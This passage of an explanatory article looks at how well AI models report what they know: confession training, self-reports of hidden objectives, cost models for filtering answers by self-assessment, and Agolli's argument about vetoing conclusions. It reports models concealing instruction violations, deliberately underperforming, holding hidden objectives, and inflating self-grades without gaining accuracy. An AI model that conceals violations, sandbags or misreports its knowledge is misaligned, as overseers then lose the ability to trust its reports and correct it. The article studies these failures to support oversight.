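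Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confession training can therefore reduce deliberate concealment, but it does little about illusions, because a model that names the wrong capital and believes it is right will not confess to an error.

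Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, they more often identified a specific failure instead of expressing uncertainty. Results seemed to get worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the confessions acknowledged the wrong answers but didn't give the reason for them. Barak and colleagues also warn that confessions may be honest about everything people ask about and still omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

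While confessing, the model can use the hidden states that produced its earlier answer, which might give it an advantage over an observer. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on another model's. Without that comparison, the confessions are good evidence that the model is candid but weak evidence that it introspects.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had learned a narrow bad habit, such as stating obvious falsehoods, and then begun to misbehave more widely. Some of the models' self-reports described the general behaviour ("I give false information") instead of repeating a training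 example. Such reports are more useful to an auditor, who can already read the training data.

### What a filter on self-reports is worth

Suppose an overseer accepts only the answers that a model claims to know. With the imaginary model that can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, the overseer accepts 850 answers, of which 570 are right. The overseer discards 120 wrong answers and 30 right ones, which raises the share of right answers from 60% to 67%.

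Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose each accepted right answer earns 1 point and each accepted wrong answer loses c points. Accepting every answer scores 600 − 400c points, while accepting only the claimed answers scores 570 − 280c. The filter is better when c is more than 0.25.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Accept everything | Accept claimed answers only | Best choice |
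|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 560 | 542 | Accept everything |
| 1 | 200 | 290 | Accept claimed answers |
| 2 | −200 | 10 | Accept claimed answers |
| 5 | −1,400 | −830 | Accept nothing unchecked |

If the penalty for a mistake is more than about 2 points, even the filtered answers lose more points than they gain, so the filter is least useful where mistakes are worst. With a 10-point penalty, the overseer would gain more points than it lost only if the number of accepted wrong answers fell from 280 to below 57. For that, the model would have to recognise its ignorance about 86% of the time, instead of 30%.

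The model's error rate also matters. In the next table, the model's introspection stays the same (it recognises 95% of what it knows and 30% of what it doesn't), and only the share of questions it can answer changes.

| Questions it can answer | Right among all answers | Right among claimed answers | The filter beats accepting everything if a mistake costs more than | Claimed answers are worth accepting if a mistake costs less than |
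|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 37% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 600 | 60% | 67% | 0.25 | 2.04 |
| 900 | 90% | 92% | 1.5 | 12.2 |

With the most knowledgeable model, the filter discards 45 right answers to remove 30 wrong ones, so it helps only when mistakes are fairly harmful. With the least knowledgeable model, it removes 210 wrong answers and 15 right ones, but most of the remaining answers are still wrong.

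An overseer who can check some answers might find the model's "no" more useful than its "yes". In the original example, 120 of the 150 answers that the model disclaims are wrong, compared with about 60 in a random sample of 150. Checking the disclaimed answers first therefore finds errors twice as fast as checking at random, although 280 errors remain among the answers the model claims to know.

### When a model disagrees with itself

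A filter lets a model's judgment of its answers override those answers. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that even a generally reliable self-assessment should not automatically override them.

In Agolli's example, an AI agent looks for security flaws in software and concludes, by sound reasoning, that a program has one. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to an error. The warning is wrong in this case, but the part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts it. The agent still keeps its conclusion, so it believes that the program has a flaw and also believes that it is not justified in believing this. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. If the conclusion still counts as knowledge, the agent also violates axiom 4, because it knows about the flaw but does not think that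 it knows.

The natural remedy is a rule Agolli calls the veto, which withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent is never akratic, but this does not by itself support the veto, because the agent could also become consistent by giving up its negative judgment. Some philosophers think the warning destroys the agent's justification, so the agent should give up the conclusion. Others think the agent is wrong to accept a misleading warning and should give up the judgment instead. A third group thinks the agent can be justified in holding both.

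The strongest defence of the veto avoids this dispute. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either keep every conclusion that receives a warning or drop them all. If most warnings are accurate, dropping them all does better. Agolli draws this defence from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks people normally cannot do better, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

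Agolli replies that an AI agent might have such sensitivity even if its self-assessment cannot draw on it. The reply depends on a distinction between three kinds of information:

- Information the system *contains*: someone who examined its internal states could recover it.
- Information the system *uses*: it affects which conclusions the system keeps.
- Information *available to self-assessment*: it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified.

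There is evidence that a model's internal signals can differ from its self-assessment. Orgad and colleagues' probes detected errors better than the models' own verdicts. In a 2025 study that Agolli cites, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, predicted whether it would abandon an answer after contrary advice. But Agolli acknowledges that no study has found the full combination the argument needs. These experiments measure whether an answer is correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. They also don't show that a signal of soundness guides what a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to its self-assessment.

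Suppose an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. It gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for dropping either. Dropping everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores −800. Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the well-founded conclusions and 45 of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that have the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. This is better than dropping everything, so the defence of the veto fails for this agent.

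The self-assessment cannot use that signal. It approves a conclusion only when it has a clue of its own, such as the result of a quick, fallible check.

| Signal | Clue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does | What its self-assessment does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Yes | No | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| No | Yes | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
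| No | No | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But the veto matters only for the 101 that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. Removing all 101 would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. A self-assessment that is reliable overall can still be unreliable where it disagrees with the agent, because disagreements tend to occur where the self-assessment is missing something.

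The self-assessment's rejections are still useful. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same points for unchecked reports, and can check a conclusion first for 0.2 points. Checking is worthwhile for the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, but not for those it approves, since 38 of those 39 are well-founded. The agent does best by keeping the rejected conclusions and checking them before reporting them, which earns 123.8 points in total. Reporting everything unchecked earns 100, and applying the veto earns 74.

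Training the agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not solve the problem. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger often repeat. The agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. The security agent shows the same disagreement, but there the self-assessment needs correcting, while here the conclusion does. Rewarding agreement could correct the faulty part of either agent, or it could change the correct part to match the faulty one.

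Agolli cites evidence of damage on each side. Models that review their own answers without outside feedback turn right answers into wrong ones more often than they correct wrong ones. When a model is rewarded according to the grades it gives its own answers, the grades rise but accuracy does not. An overseer who rewards a model for the answers it claims to know should expect a similar result, with the model claiming to know more without becoming more accurate.

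Agolli proposes an alternative principle called Comparative Authority. A negative self-assessment should prompt further scrutiny, but it should be able to remove conclusions only if there is evidence that this helps the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Designers should also give the self-assessment the information it lacks, but keep its independent checks so that it doesn't just repeat the agent's conclusions.

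The argument is a good reason not to judge a self-assessment by its overall accuracy. Its case against the veto is weaker when mistakes are more harmful. In the worked example, if keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost 1.3 points instead of 1, the 57 well-founded conclusions would no longer make up for the 44 ill-founded ones, and dropping all 101 would be slightly better than keeping them. A veto can therefore be the right policy even if the self-assessment is wrong in most disagreements.

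The 1,000-question model shows the opposite pattern to Agolli's agent. Only 69% of its judgments about itself are right, but when it disclaims an answer, that answer is wrong 80% of the time. By Agolli's standard, it would still get a veto wherever a mistake loses more than a quarter of a point.

### Which failures cost most

In the 1,000-question example, with a mistake costing 1 point, removing all the illusions would gain the overseer 280 points, while removing all the omissions would gain 30. Omissions would matter more only if a mistake cost less than about 0.11 points. The consequences also depend on how easily someone can catch the failure, which suggests this order, from worst to mildest:

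1. Knowing denial. This is dishonesty and not a failure of introspection, but it belongs at the top because the false reports may be concentrated on the very questions the overseer cares about most.
2. Illusions from false associations. The model repeats the error consistently, its hidden states give little sign of it, and it has nothing to confess. Usually only an outside source will reveal it.
3. Illusions where the model has nothing to recall. These are common, but probes and repeated sampling catch many of them, and models can learn to decline such questions.
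4. Omissions. The user usually loses only an answer that the model could have given.
5. Failures to know that one knows that one knows. An overseer who has a reliable report of what the model knows has little use for the next level up.

Omissions matter more when silence is dangerous. A model that knows two drugs interact badly but thinks it doesn't know may fail to warn a patient. Omissions also matter more when evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, because they make the model look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore test for the ability directly instead of relying on the model's report.

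### What overseers should require

Developers should measure a model's self-knowledge again after every update, because training on new facts can improve its answers while making it worse at judging whether they are correct. A filter that relies on these judgments may then discard correct answers, even if it worked for the previous version.

Overseers should also compare the model's reports with an outside predictor that sees the question and the model's past results. If the predictor does as well, overseers can use it instead of the reports, and the model cannot mislead them by misreporting what it knows. If the model does better, its reports add information that overseers could not get from its past results.

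Finally, they should publish the omission and illusion rates separately, because a single score hides the trade-off between them. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, obscure facts and details missing from a document. Their overall score combines three measures:

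score = 0.30 × (share of replies that decline or hedge) + 0.45 × (share that are not flatly stated errors) + 0.25 × (calibration of flatly stated answers)

Claude 5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.81, just ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.80. If we leave out calibration and keep the other two weights in proportion, Haiku leads 0.88 to 0.80. Şenol and colleagues say that the weights reflect their own judgment of how harmful each failure is, and that hospitals or courts might need different ones.

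The formula also favours caution. Leaving calibration aside, a declined question counts towards both of the first two measures and contributes 0.75, while a correct answer stated without hedging contributes only 0.45. A model could so raise its score by declining obscure questions that it would have answered correctly. An overseer choosing a filter needs both error rates and the share of questions the model can answer, measured on the kind of questions the model will face.
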